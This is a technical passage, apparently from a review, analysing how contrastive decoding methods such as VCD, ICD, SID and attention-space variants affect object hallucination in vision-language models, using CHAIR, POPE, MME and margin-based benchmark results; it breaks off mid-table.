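The constraint improved all six scores, and adding either contrast made all six worse. On MME perception, the constraint added 110.3 points to direct sampling and VCD's contrast took away 30.7, leaving VCD with a gain of 79.6. On the captions and LLaVA-Bench, the losses from VCD's contrast are close to those under greedy decoding. On CHAIR-S, for example, VCD is 3.4 points worse than constraint-only sampling, and under greedy decoding it is 3.8 points worse than the plain model. This agreement makes chance a less likely explanation, though Yin and colleagues report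 no repeated runs.

### Captions and longer answers

In a caption, the model chooses among thousands of tokens at every step, so the two-option formula does not apply directly. To measure how much the constraint changes such text, Bendre and colleagues generated one answer to each of the 60 LLaVA-Bench questions with greedy decoding, one with direct sampling and one with constraint-only sampling, repeating the last for several values of β. They compared the answers by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens that two texts share divided by the number of distinct tokens that occur in either.

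| β | LLaVA-1.5-7B: similarity to greedy | LLaVA-1.5-7B: similarity to sampling | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: similarity to greedy | InternVL3-8B: similarity to greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no constraint) | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
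| 1 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

As β rises, the answers become more similar to the greedy ones, while their similarity to a directly sampled answer changes much less. At β = 1 they should be identical to the greedy answers, since only the top token remains. Bendre and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to ties between tokens, because choosing a different token at a tie can change all the text that follows.

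They also point out that at the usual β = 0.1, constrained answers are already closer to greedy answers than to sampled ones. The first row shows that this is also true of answers sampled with no constraint. Two random samples can stray from the most probable text in different directions, so each may resemble that text more than it resembles the other. The first two rows show that the default constraint moves the wording only a small part of the way from unconstrained sampling to greedy decoding. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the step from β = 0 to β = 0.1 covers about a tenth of the distance to the value at β = 1. It covers 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 6% for InternVL3.

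A small change in wording can still remove many errors if the few tokens the constraint blocks are the ones that introduce false objects. On CHAIR, Bendre and colleagues had the three models describe 500 MSCOCO images in detail, at temperature 1 and α = 1. Each cell gives CHAIR-S, then CHAIR-I, and lower is better.

| Decoding | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 31.2 / 10.4 | 33.5 / 9.1 | 57.4 / 17.3 |
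| Constraint only, β = 0.1 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 29.7 / 8.4 | 53.4 / 16.3 |
| VCD, β = 0.1 | 28.8 / 8.9 | 33.5 / 9.5 | 57.2 / 17.4 |
| VCD, β = 0.2 | 25.1 / 8.1 | 33.1 / 9.1 | 56.2 / 16.5 |
| SID, β = 0.1 | 29.6 / 9.9 | 33.2 / 9.3 | 51.8 / 15.0 |
| SID, β = 0.2 | 27.8 / 8.6 | 33.0 / 9.2 | 51.5 / 14.8 |
| Greedy decoding | 22.8 / 7.3 | 29.4 / 8.1 | 50.0 / 13.9 |

On the two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the constraint alone closed more than 90% of the gap in CHAIR-S between sampling and greedy decoding. It also beat VCD and SID by 3.5 to 6.1 points at the same β. Adding either method's contrast to the constraint undid most of the constraint's improvement over sampling.

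The results were different on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the constraint closed about half the gap in CHAIR-S. VCD with the same constraint did no better than direct sampling, but SID scored 51.8, 1.6 points better than the constraint alone, and its CHAIR-I was also lower (15.0 against 16.3). With 500 captions, chance can easily move CHAIR-S by two points, so this lead is weak evidence that SID's contrast helps. It still conflicts with Bendre and colleagues' conclusion that none of the improvement in captions comes from the contrast. Their argument against SID on this model has to rest on greedy decoding, which scored 50.0 with a single pass, and on a separate control in which random noise did as well as the contrast.

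Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered CHAIR-S for VCD and SID on all three models. The largest drop was for VCD on Qwen2.5-VL, from 28.8 to 25.1. We would expect this if the constraint, rather than the contrast, reduces hallucination. But the table has no constraint-only run at β = 0.2, so it doesn't show how much the contrast raises CHAIR-S at that setting.

The LLaVA-Bench scores, which a language model assigns and where higher is better, are less uniform. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 56.1 with direct sampling, 56.7 with constraint-only sampling and 62.1 with greedy decoding. In the same order, Qwen2.5-VL scored 73.9, 80.6 and 83.6, and InternVL3 scored 76.3, 77.1 and 79.3. The constraint closed about two thirds of the gap between direct sampling and greedy decoding for Qwen2.5-VL, but only a tenth for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The test has only 60 questions and a single judge, so the small gains may be noise.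 Bendre and colleagues did not report LLaVA-Bench scores for contrastive methods.

### Contrastive methods without the constraint

Huo and colleagues, who developed SID, did the opposite and removed the constraint from the contrastive methods. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B with direct sampling. The POPE columns show accuracy on MSCOCO images.

| Method | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | MME perception | POPE random | POPE adversarial |
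|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 51.3 | 16.8 | 1471.5 | 84.9 | 78.7 |
| VCD | 48.0 | 14.3 | 1481.9 | 87.7 | 80.9 |
| VCD without the constraint | 51.9 | 17.2 | 1457.1 | 83.3 | 76.2 |
| ICD | 48.7 | 13.9 | 1479.7 | 86.9 | 79.1 |
| ICD without the constraint | 52.2 | 16.6 | 1448.5 | 82.7 | 75.4 |
| SID | 45.0 | 11.7 | 1487.3 | 88.8 | 82.6 |
| SID without the constraint | 46.5 | 12.2 | 1484.6 | 87.2 | 82.2 |

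Without the constraint, VCD and ICD were worse than direct sampling on every measure except ICD's CHAIR-I. SID lost little. Its CHAIR-S rose from 45.0 to 46.5 but was still 4.8 points better than direct sampling, about three quarters of its original gain. This is the main evidence against the view that the constraint accounts for all of the methods' gains. Huo and colleagues conclude that SID's weakened pass produces less random noise than VCD's or ICD's.

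Removing the constraint from VCD lowered its score on the random questions by 4.4 points, but adding it to the plain model gained only 1.8 points in Yin and colleagues' test on the same image collection. Part of the difference may come from the set-up, since Huo and colleagues took VCD's constrained POPE scores from the original paper and ran only the unconstrained version themselves. But the two numbers could differ even with the same set-up, because the contrast can raise improbable tokens, leaving more for the constraint to remove than in the plain model. An ablation that only switches the constraint off therefore overstates what the constraint would achieve alone. Huo and colleagues did not test the constraint alone, but when they lowered VCD's contrast strength to 0.1, leaving almost nothing but the constraint, its POPE score fell close to that of direct sampling.

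SID may also be robust because its subtraction acts partly like a lower sampling temperature. Suppose the weakened pass gives all plausible tokens the same logit. Subtracting it then leaves their order unchanged, but with α = 1 the factor (1 + α) doubles the differences between their logits, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.5. In the kitchen example, this would raise "chair" from 63.6% to 86.5%. In 2022, Li and colleagues described the corresponding special case of their own method, in which a uniform weakened pass makes contrastive decoding look for the text with the highest probability under the original model. SID's weakened pass answers yes-or-no questions little better than chance, so it may be partly uninformative in this way. If so, SID without the constraint would still push sampling towards greedy decoding. Running the plain model at temperature 0.5 would test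 this.

Sharpening can't explain a gain under greedy decoding, because it doesn't change the order of the tokens. Huo and colleagues report that SID lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S from 49.6 to 44.2 with greedy decoding, but Yin and colleagues found a rise from 21.6 to 24.9. The scores without SID are so far apart that the two groups must have set up the caption task differently, and neither result is enough to dismiss the other.

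The 2023 VCD paper includes a sweep over β on MME, using LLaVA-1.5 with sampling and α = 1. It reports the spread over repeated runs.

| β | Four hallucination subtasks | All perception subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 577 ± 11 | 1299 ± 39 |
| 0.001 | 574 ± 6 | 1299 ± 40 |
| 0.01 | 583 ± 19 | 1324 ± 38 |
| 0.1 | 592 ± 36 | 1341 ± 56 |
| 0.2 | 592 ± 7 | 1343 ± 13 |
| 0.5 | 635 ± 8 | 1474 ± 16 |

Up to β = 0.2, the changes are about as large as the spread. VCD scores best in the sweep at β = 0.5, where its perception score rises by 131 points. The paper treats this as a sign that the constraint is critical for reducing hallucination, but this is also the setting where the contrast has the least influence. At β = 0.5, a yes-or-no question keeps both answers only if the less likely one has at least a third of the probability, so sampling and the contrast can rarely change the answer. As β approaches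 1, every contrastive method turns into plain greedy decoding, because only the original model's top token survives. On the same perception subtasks, Yin and colleagues measured 1475.1 for greedy decoding without the contrast, almost exactly VCD's score at β = 0.5, and 1389.9 for greedy decoding with the contrast.

Another test in the VCD paper fits this reading. On POPE's random questions, the plain model's accuracy ranged from 79.3% with top-k sampling at temperature 1.5 to 87.1% with greedy decoding. With VCD, it ranged only from 87.0% to 88.5%. VCD's gain was larger when sampling was noisier, rising from 1.4 points under greedy decoding to 7.7 points in the noisiest setting. A constraint that deletes unlikely answers before the temperature takes effect would produce this pattern, but the 1.4-point gain under greedy decoding must come from the contrast, whether through better recognition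 of objects or through more yes answers.

Chen and colleagues tested VCD, ICD, SID and AvisC on LLaVA-1.5-7B with the constraint on (β = 0.1) and off (β = 0). Switching it on lowered CHAIR on AMBER descriptions and raised F1 on POPE for all four methods. CHAIR fell even though the AMBER runs also used top-p 0.9 and top-k 50, which already cut off unlikely tokens. Those two filters came after the contrast and used the adjusted scores, so a token whose score the contrast had raised could pass them. The constraint would still remove that token for its low original probability.

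Chen and colleagues also tested all four methods with the constraint off in a multiple-choice task, in which the model had to pick which one of five objects was in the picture. On 200 images, the plain model answered 70.0% of the questions correctly, VCD 68.5%, ICD 72.0%, SID 76.5% and AvisC 80.5%. The constraint can't have produced the gains of SID and AvisC. With 200 questions, ICD's 2-point gain could be chance, but AvisC's 10.5-point gain is hard to attribute to chance. All five runs used sampling, though, so some of the advantage could again come from larger margins rather than a better ranking of the objects.

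The same question arises for text models. In *Delta*, Huang and Chen (2025) created the weakened pass by replacing 70% of the prompt's tokens with a placeholder, and used β = 0.1 and a contrast strength of 0.3. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on several question sets, with sampling at temperature 1 and without sampling, and counted exact matches with the expected answer.

| Dataset | Plain, sampling | Delta, sampling | Plain, no sampling | Delta, no sampling |
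|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 35.4 | 43.2 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| Natural Questions | 9.3 | 11.8 | 14.9 | 14.6 |
| SQuAD v1.1 | 57.5 | 61.9 | 58.8 | 61.8 |
| SQuAD v2 | 40.1 | 46.2 | 41.3 | 47.8 |

On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Delta gained 7.8 and 2.5 points with sampling but nothing without it, and the plain model without sampling beat Delta with sampling. The constraint could explain this pattern, although Huang and Chen did not test it alone. On the two SQuAD sets, which supply a passage with each question, Delta gained 3.0 and 6.5 points even without sampling, so those gains need another explanation. On SQuAD v2, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, the whole improvement without sampling came from the unanswerable questions, where exact matches rose from 23.6% to 38.2%, while on the answerable ones they fell from 59.1% to 57.5%.

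## What the contrast does to true and hallucinated tokens

Some of the gains in the previous section remained without the constraint or without sampling, so the contrast must sometimes help. Whether it reduces hallucination depends on how it affects a true token relative to the false token competing for the same position.

### When the contrast favours the true token

Let A be the true token and B the hallucinated one, and let Δ be a token's original logit minus its weakened logit. Contrastive decoding adds αΔ to each original logit. The margin, A's logit minus B's, therefore becomes

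new margin = original margin + α(Δ_A − Δ_B)

Chen and colleagues base their benchmark on this equation. The contrast helps A against B only if Δ_A is larger than Δ_B, whatever their signs. In the kitchen example, noise lowered only the logit of "bowl", so Δ was 0 for "chair" and 1.5 for "bowl", and the margin of "bowl" over "chair" went from −1 to 0.5. If the noise had lowered both logits by a further 10, the contrast would have raised both by 10 more and the margin would still be 0.5. A contrast can therefore raise a hallucinated token without doing harm, as long as it raises the true one more.

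Under greedy decoding, improving the true token's margin changes the output only if that token ends up with the highest score. *Beyond Logits* derives the condition for two tokens to swap places. If B leads A in the original pass, the contrast reverses their order when B's lead in the weakened pass is more than (1 + α)/α times its original lead. At α = 1, the hallucinated token's lead must be more than twice as large in the weakened pass as in the original. In the kitchen example, "chair" led by 1 in the original pass and by 2.5 in the weakened pass, so the contrast reverses the order. At α = 3, the factor falls from 2 to 1.33. The same condition applies when the original pass is right, so a stronger contrast also makes it easier for a false token to overtake a true one.

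Huo and colleagues similarly say that in an ideal weakened pass, the true object becomes unlikely while objects that often occur with it stay likely. Their tests suggest that noisy images and misleading instructions often fail to do this. The correct token usually remained the most probable even in the weakened pass, so subtracting that pass did little to promote it.

### The contrast as a lower temperature

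A contrast can also improve sampled scores without any information about which token is true. The previous section described the extreme case, in which a weakened pass with no preference halves the effective temperature at α = 1. More generally, suppose the weakened logits are c times the original ones. Then

new logit = (1 + α) × original − αc × original = (1 + α − αc) × original

Multiplying all logits by the same positive number is equivalent to changing the temperature, here to 1/(1 + α − αc). The table shows the effect on two yes-or-no questions at α = 1.

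| c | Equivalent temperature | A 91.2% answer becomes | A 70% answer becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 76.3% | 60.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 91.2% | 70.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 97.1% | 78.1% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 99.1% | 84.5% |

At c = 0, an answer split of 91.2% to 8.8% sharpens to 99.1% to 0.9%. At β = 0.1, the constraint already removes the less likely answer in that split, but it has no effect on a 70% to 30% split. Sharpening can therefore bring sampling closer to greedy decoding on the uncertain questions that the constraint does not affect.

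The factor (1 + α) in the formula is meant to prevent such side effects. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) describes it as a way to keep the strength of the contrast separate from the sampling temperature. The derivation shows that this works fully only at c = 1, when the logits of both passes have the same scale. The formula in the ICD paper lacks the "1 +", which leaves a factor of 1 − αc, so the subtraction flattens the distribution instead of sharpening it. In the original contrastive method, Li and colleagues could adjust c directly because they divided the small model's logits by a separate temperature. A high temperature brought the small model's distribution close to uniform, which corresponds to c = 0.

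Real weakened passes are not exact scaled copies. But we can write the weakened logits as c times the original ones plus a remainder, and then

Δ_A − Δ_B = (1 − c) × original margin − (remainder of A − remainder of B)

When c is below 1, the first term favours whichever token is already ahead. Only the remainder can help a true token that is behind, and it must outweigh the first term to do so. A positive change in margin on a question the model already gets right may therefore be only sharpening.

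Greedy decoding removes this effect. Where sampling is necessary, researchers could lower the plain model's temperature until its distributions have the same average entropy (a measure of how spread out they are) as the contrastive method's. If the contrastive method still performs better, it must have improved the ranking of tokens.

Huo and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE with sampling and greedy decoding. The table shows the plain model's accuracy on MSCOCO images and how many points each method added.

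| POPE version | Decoding | Plain model | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Sampling | 84.9 | +2.8 | +2.0 | +3.9 |
| Random | Greedy | 88.8 | −1.0 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| Adversarial | Sampling | 78.7 | +2.2 | +0.4 | +3.9 |
| Adversarial | Greedy | 79.3 | +1.6 | +0.9 | +4.0 |

On the random questions, the gains of VCD and ICD turn into losses under greedy decoding, and most of SID's gain disappears. The constraint and the sharpening can explain this, but they can't explain SID's 4-point gain on the adversarial questions under greedy decoding. For that gain, the contrast must have changed which answer was most probable, either through better recognition of objects or through a general shift towards yes or no.

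### Measuring margins directly

Chen and colleagues designed their benchmark, CONCOR, to measure the margins themselves. For each of 2,000 MSCOCO images, they asked the model which of five objects is visible. One option is true and four are false. Of the false options, one often occurs with something in the picture, one fits the scene as a whole, one fits it badly and one is random. For a picture with a backpack, a book, a cell phone and a knife, the true option was "backpack" and the false ones were "person", "dining table", "zebra" and "sink".

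The model answers with a letter from A to E, and each option takes each position once. The researchers read the logits at the answer's first token, before any filtering. These choices prevent the constraint, the wording of earlier text and a preference for yes from affecting the measured margins. For each question, they subtract the average Δ of the four false options from the Δ of the true one.

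Each cell below gives the mean change in margin, the share of questions where the margin moved in favour of the true object, and accuracy, all at α = 1. InstructBLIP is another open vision-language model.

| Model | No contrast | VCD | ICD | SID | AvisC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.1% accuracy | −0.029 / 41.6% / 69.2% | 0.393 / 93.6% / 77.5% | 1.279 / 74.7% / 81.5% | 3.254 / 98.3% / 83.1% |
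| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.2% accuracy | 0.178 / 60.8% / 85.1% | 0.120 / 83.3% / 87.7% | 4.151 / 97.0% / 93.0% | 4.683 / 98.5% / 91.0% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 47.2% accuracy | −0.078 / 33.9% / 41.2% | −0.059 / 42.4% / 41.7% | 0.357 / 75.1% / 50.1% | 1.525 / 97.2% / 71.3% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 21.8% accuracy | −0.025 / 40.9% / 20.6% | −0.370 / 5.6% / 12.8% | 0.491 / 88.3% / 31.6% | 0.760 / 92.0% / 39.8% |

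VCD lowered accuracy on all four models. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it corrected 62 wrong answers and made 100 correct ones wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. SID and AvisC improved both the margin and accuracy on every model. ICD's effect depended on the model. It moved the margin in the right direction on 93.6% of questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B but on only 5.6% with InstructBLIP-13B, where accuracy fell by 9 points.

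A better average margin doesn't guarantee better accuracy. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, VCD improved the margin on most questions but lost 2.1 points of accuracy. AvisC had a larger mean margin change than SID on that model, but SID answered more questions correctly. The margin averages over all four false options, while an answer usually depends on the strongest of them.

Chen and colleagues also wrote 200 questions with two to four true options, and accepted an answer if it named at least one true object and no false one. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy was 88.0% without a contrast, 87.5% with VCD, 91.0% with ICD and with SID, and 94.0% with AvisC. In smaller single-answer tests with the same model, AvisC had the largest mean margin change, followed by SID, ICD and VCD. This order held for four ways of choosing the false options, for images from two other collections, and after the researchers deleted 10%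 or 20% of the object annotations. The order changed with both 13B models, where VCD had a better mean margin than ICD.

### How much of the result could be sharpening

None of these checks addresses sharpening, which would appear with any images and any set of options. Chen and colleagues report accuracy only under sampling, with no greedy baseline. Their majority vote over the five rotated versions of each question recovers only part of the accuracy lost to sampling.

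Suppose the model gives the true option a probability of 40% and each false option 15%. Greedy decoding would always choose the true option, but sampling would get a majority of the five versions right only 32% of the time. Contrasting with a weakened pass that has no preference among the options would raise the true option's probability to 64% and the chance of a majority to 75%. An uninformative contrast could therefore produce a larger increase than AvisC's increase from 47.2% to 71.3% on InstructBLIP-7B.

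Sharpening affects the margins too. If the weakened logits are 0.9 times the original ones and the true option leads the average false one by 4, the margin grows by 0.4, close to ICD's mean on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The margin would grow on every question where the true option leads the average false one, which is a weaker condition than leading all four. So even if the margin grows on more than 90% of questions, that doesn't prove that a method corrects errors.

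Chen and colleagues' figures for the answers each method corrected provide a partial test for pure sharpening. Pure sharpening raises tokens in the order of their original logits, so the strongest false option should rise more than the other false ones. On the 255 questions that AvisC corrected, the true option rose by 17.44, the strongest false option by 16.16 and the others by 14.49 on average, as expected from sharpening. On the 288 questions that SID corrected, the true option rose by 2.05, the strongest false option fell by 0.64 and the others rose by 0.03. Sharpening can't lower the strongest false option relative to the weaker ones, so SID changed the ranking in some cases.

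The favourable averages, however, cover only questions that SID corrected, so they are not evidence that it works. VCD shows the same pattern on its 62 corrected questions, with the true option up by 1.13 and the strongest false one down by 0.27. On the 81 questions where SID introduced an error, the true option fell by 0.76 and the false option that replaced it rose by 1.52. The counts are better evidence, since SID corrected far more answers (288) than it spoiled (81). A greedy run would show how many of the 288 corrected errors were due only to unlucky sampling by the plain model.

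### A stronger contrast

Tripling α triples every change in margin without altering its direction. Chen and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose accuracy without a contrast was 71.1%.

| Method | Share of margins moved the right way | Accuracy at α = 1 | Accuracy at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

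ICD and AvisC, which moved nearly all margins in the right direction, gained 5.7 and 4.1 points respectively, while SID and VCD lost 4.3 and 5.9. Chen and colleagues conclude that a stronger contrast helps when its direction is reliable and otherwise amplifies errors. This fits the condition for two tokens to swap places, because at α = 3 a smaller error in the weakened pass is enough to overturn a correct answer.

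The losses are good evidence that VCD and SID reorder the options, often wrongly. They are hard to explain by sharpening, which keeps the same top option and so tends to help a model that is usually right. The gains are less informative because sharpening alone could produce them. If the weakened pass shrinks all margins a little, a higher α lowers the effective temperature further, and sampled accuracy rises toward greedy accuracy. The link between reliability and the best α is also only suggestive, because it rests on four methods and one model.

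Hallucination in captions can also depend strongly on α. In *Beyond Logits*, VCD's CHAIR-I on LLaVA-1.5-7B was best at α = 1 (16.2) and worsened to 24.3 at α = 1.5.

### Object words in captions

Bendre and colleagues examined the adjustments as models wrote captions. At every step they took the ten highest-scoring tokens, kept those that name an object on CHAIR's list, and checked whether the object was in the picture. They recorded Δ for these candidates and, separately, for the object tokens that ended up in the caption. The table gives the average Δ for true and false objects and the difference between them.

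| Model and method | In the caption: true / false | Difference | Among the top ten: true / false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD | 0.210 / 0.451 | −0.241 | 0.061 / 0.016 | +0.045 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, SID | 0.845 / 0.270 | +0.575 | 0.505 / −0.193 | +0.698 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ICD | 0.091 / 0.123 | −0.032 | 0.087 / 0.089 | −0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VCD | −0.343 / 0.026 | −0.369 | −0.327 / −0.250 | −0.077 |
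| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SID | 1.212 / 0.662 | +0.550 | 0.565 / 0.225 | +0.340 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ICD | 0.221 / 0.182 | +0.039 | 0.105 / 0.094 | +0.011 |
| InternVL3-8B, VCD | 0.327 / 0.798 | −0.471 | −0.027 / −0.018 | −0.009 |
| InternVL3-8B, SID | 2.865 / 2.458 | +0.407 | 1.084 / 0.428 | +0.656 |
| InternVL3-8B, ICD | 0.138 / 0.324 | −0.186 | 0.013 / 0.063 | −0.050 |

Bendre and colleagues emphasise that all three methods raised the false objects in the captions more often than they lowered them, on every model, and conclude that the contrast works in the opposite direction to the one intended. But the margin condition depends on the difference between true and false tokens, and the methods differ on that measure. SID raised true objects more than false ones on all three models, in both sets of tokens. With InternVL3, it raised 87.6% of the false objects in the captions and 90.6% of the true ones,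 and it raised the true ones by more on average. VCD raised false objects more than true ones in five of the six comparisons, and ICD made almost no difference in most of them.

The objects in finished captions are also a biased sample. If the contrast lowers a false object enough to keep it out of the caption, that object is never counted. The remaining false objects are therefore disproportionately ones that the contrast raised, even if the method works well. This selection affects the top-ten candidates less, and among them SID on LLaVA-1.5-7B works as intended, raising 58.7% of true objects and lowering 61.2% of false ones. Bendre and colleagues acknowledge this case but treat it as the exception among nine.

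The averages have two weaknesses as evidence for SID. They pool tokens from different steps and pictures, while the margin condition compares two tokens at the same step. Also, if true objects tend to have higher original logits than false ones, sharpening alone would give the true objects a larger Δ. Despite the favourable averages, SID's captions contained more hallucinations than those from constraint-only sampling on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. The contrast also affects the other words in a caption, and Chen and colleagues found that wording can affect which objects a model mentions later.

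### Replacing the contrast with noise

Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast on LLaVA-1.5-7B with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The distribution had the same mean and standard deviation as the method's adjustments to the top-ten candidates. They kept the constraint at β = 0.1 and averaged each score over three runs.

Lower CHAIR scores are better. On CHAIR-S, VCD scored 57.2 and its random substitute 51.4, while SID scored 51.8 and its substitute 51.5. On CHAIR-I, VCD scored 17.4 and its substitute 14.1, while SID and its substitute both scored 15.0. Since the substitutes are random noise and contain no information about the picture, Bendre and colleagues conclude that the adjustments contain no signal about hallucination.

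That conclusion is too broad for VCD, whose adjustments did 5.8 points worse than noise of the same size. Merely uninformative adjustments should have done about as well as the noise, so VCD's adjustments apparently have a structure that harms captions. This fits the larger Δ that VCD gave to false objects.

SID's contrast brought no measurable benefit over noise in these captions. But the averages suggest that SID changes the margins between true and false objects.

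The noise also did surprisingly well. The paper says that each generation step gets an independent draw, but not whether each token does. One draw shared by all tokens would leave the probabilities unchanged and reproduce constraint-only sampling, which scored 53.4. Separate draws would make the choice of token more random, so we would expect slightly more errors. Both noise runs scored about 2 points better than constraint-only sampling, a difference that could be due to chance with 500 captions. The most likely explanation is that the noise had little effect and the constraint produced the improvement.

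*DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on contrastive decoding for more efficient reasoning, uses a stricter control that shuffles the actual differences between the two contrasted passes among the tokens that survive top-p filtering. Each step keeps the same set of adjustments but applies them to the wrong tokens. Applied to hallucination, this control would show whether it matters which token receives which adjustment, but not why. Shuffling also breaks the link between a token's adjustment and its original logit, which removes any sharpening, so a temperature-matched run would still be necessary.

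### Where the two studies disagree

Chen and colleagues and Bendre and colleagues agree more in their measurements than in their conclusions. In both sets of measurements, VCD gives true objects no consistent advantage on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and SID favours them on average. Bendre and colleagues did not test AvisC, which had the best margins in Chen and colleagues' study.

The data conflict on ICD. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chen and colleagues found a mean margin change of 0.393 in favour of the true object. In captions from the same model, the difference was −0.002 among the top-ten candidates and −0.032 among the objects mentioned. The difference between the tasks may explain this. CONCOR compares five answer letters at a single position, after a prompt that lists all the objects, whereas a caption requires the model to produce the object's name. Huo and colleagues observed that models usually refuse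 to describe a picture when given ICD's misleading instruction. A weakened pass that is about to produce a refusal probably gives little information about which object should come next. ICD's poor margins with InstructBLIP are another sign that its favourable result on LLaVA-1.5-7B does not generalise.

### Moving the contrast into attention

*Beyond Logits* (ICML 2026) traces the weaknesses of contrastive decoding to the subtraction of logits. It proposes attention contrastive decoding (ACD), which still uses a weakened pass but compares the attention each input position receives in the two passes. ACD multiplies the original attention weights by 1 + α. Where the weakened pass gives a position more attention than the original pass does, ACD also subtracts α times the weakened weight. It does this in every layer, then computes the logits as usual, without subtracting logits or applying a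 plausibility constraint. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Jo, 2026) also moves the contrast into attention and reports up to half the delay of methods that need several passes.

The argument for ACD is that attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so subtracting them can't produce values as extreme as subtracting logits can. To test this, the paper measured how far each method moved LLaVA-1.5-7B's token probabilities while it described 500 images. VCD moved them by an average total variation distance of 0.653 and ACD by 0.131, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

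The figure for VCD is hard to reconcile with Bendre and colleagues' data, in which VCD's adjustments to the top ten candidate tokens had a standard deviation of only 0.38. Adjustments of that size would typically move about a tenth of the probability between two equally likely tokens. The two groups may have set up VCD differently, or the large changes may be to tokens outside the top ten.

Under greedy decoding, the true token can replace a hallucinated one only if the two swap places in the ranking, so a small shift is not an advantage in itself. *Beyond Logits* nevertheless treats swaps in token order as a failure that ACD avoids. The paper does not measure whether ACD improves the margin between true and false objects.

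The paper has stronger evidence that subtracting logits can damage text. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, VCD gave malformed answers, such as endless loops of non-English text, to 12.8% of POPE questions and 69.2% of MME questions, while ACD gave none. The subtraction could cause this by making other tokens overtake the token that ends the answer. The paper's explanation, that the subtraction pushes the end token below the constraint's threshold, can't be right as stated, because the constraint uses the original probabilities, which the subtraction doesn't change. The 4B version of the same model gave almost no malformed answers, so VCD doesn't cause this failure in every model.

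The paper also splits the images by whether the plain model's description contained a hallucinated object. On images where it did not, CHAIR-I was 8.2 with VCD and 4.5 with ACD. VCD is not responsible for all of the 8.2, because a second random caption from the plain model would probably contain some errors too. Comparing VCD with ACD is fairer, and suggests that ACD introduces fewer new errors. On images where the plain model had hallucinated, the scores were nearly the same, at 23.0 with VCD and 22.6 with ACD.

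Over all images, ACD had a lower CHAIR-S score than VCD under both sampling (51.0 vs. 51.8) and greedy decoding (50.5 vs. 51.6). The plain model scored 54.1 under sampling, but the paper gives no greedy score for it.

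## Yes-or-no benchmarks and the shift towards yes

If a contrastive method improves accuracy on POPE under greedy decoding, neither sharpening nor the plausibility constraint can be the reason. The gain may come from better object recognition or just from more frequent yes answers.

### How a constant can raise accuracy

Suppose a test asks about 100 objects that are in the pictures and 100 that are not, and the model answers yes whenever the logit of "yes" is higher than that of "no". We then add the same constant to the "yes" logit on every question, without using any information about the pictures.

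| Constant added | Yes to present objects | Yes to absent objects | Accuracy | Yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 83.5% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 85.5% | 51.5% |
| 2 | 95 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 77.5% | 67.5% |

The constant of 1 changes the 20 closest "no" answers to "yes". Twelve of these answers are about objects that are present and eight are about absent objects, so accuracy rises, although the model now hallucinates twice as many objects. Raising the constant from 1 to 2 changes another 32 answers to "yes", 24 of them about absent objects, so accuracy falls. The model ranks the 200 questions in the same order throughout, and only the threshold for answering "yes" changes.

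Two rates make this visible. The true-positive rate is the share of present objects to which the model says yes, and the false-positive rate is the share of absent objects to which it says yes. On a test that is half yes and half no, anyone can work out both from the published accuracy and yes rate:

true-positive rate = accuracy + yes rate − 50

false-positive rate = yes rate − accuracy + 50

Under greedy decoding, a method that raises the true-positive rate and lowers the false-positive rate must have improved discrimination, because shifting the threshold alone moves both rates in the same direction. If both rates rise, the method needs to be compared with a plain threshold shift that gives the same yes rate.

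*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies signal detection theory to yes-or-no answers about whether two photographs show the same animal. It measures discrimination as d′ = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate), where z is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. In theory, d′ stays constant when only the threshold for answering yes moves. But in *Represented but misread* (2026), changes meant to affect only the response bias of language models altered d′ by 0.14 on average, so small differences in d′ are weak evidence of a difference in discrimination.

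### VCD and SID under greedy decoding

Yin and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on an easy version of POPE, where the model says no too often, and on a hard one, where it says yes too often. The last two columns follow from the formulas above.

| POPE version | Decoding | Accuracy | Yes rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | Plain | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
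| MSCOCO, random | VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
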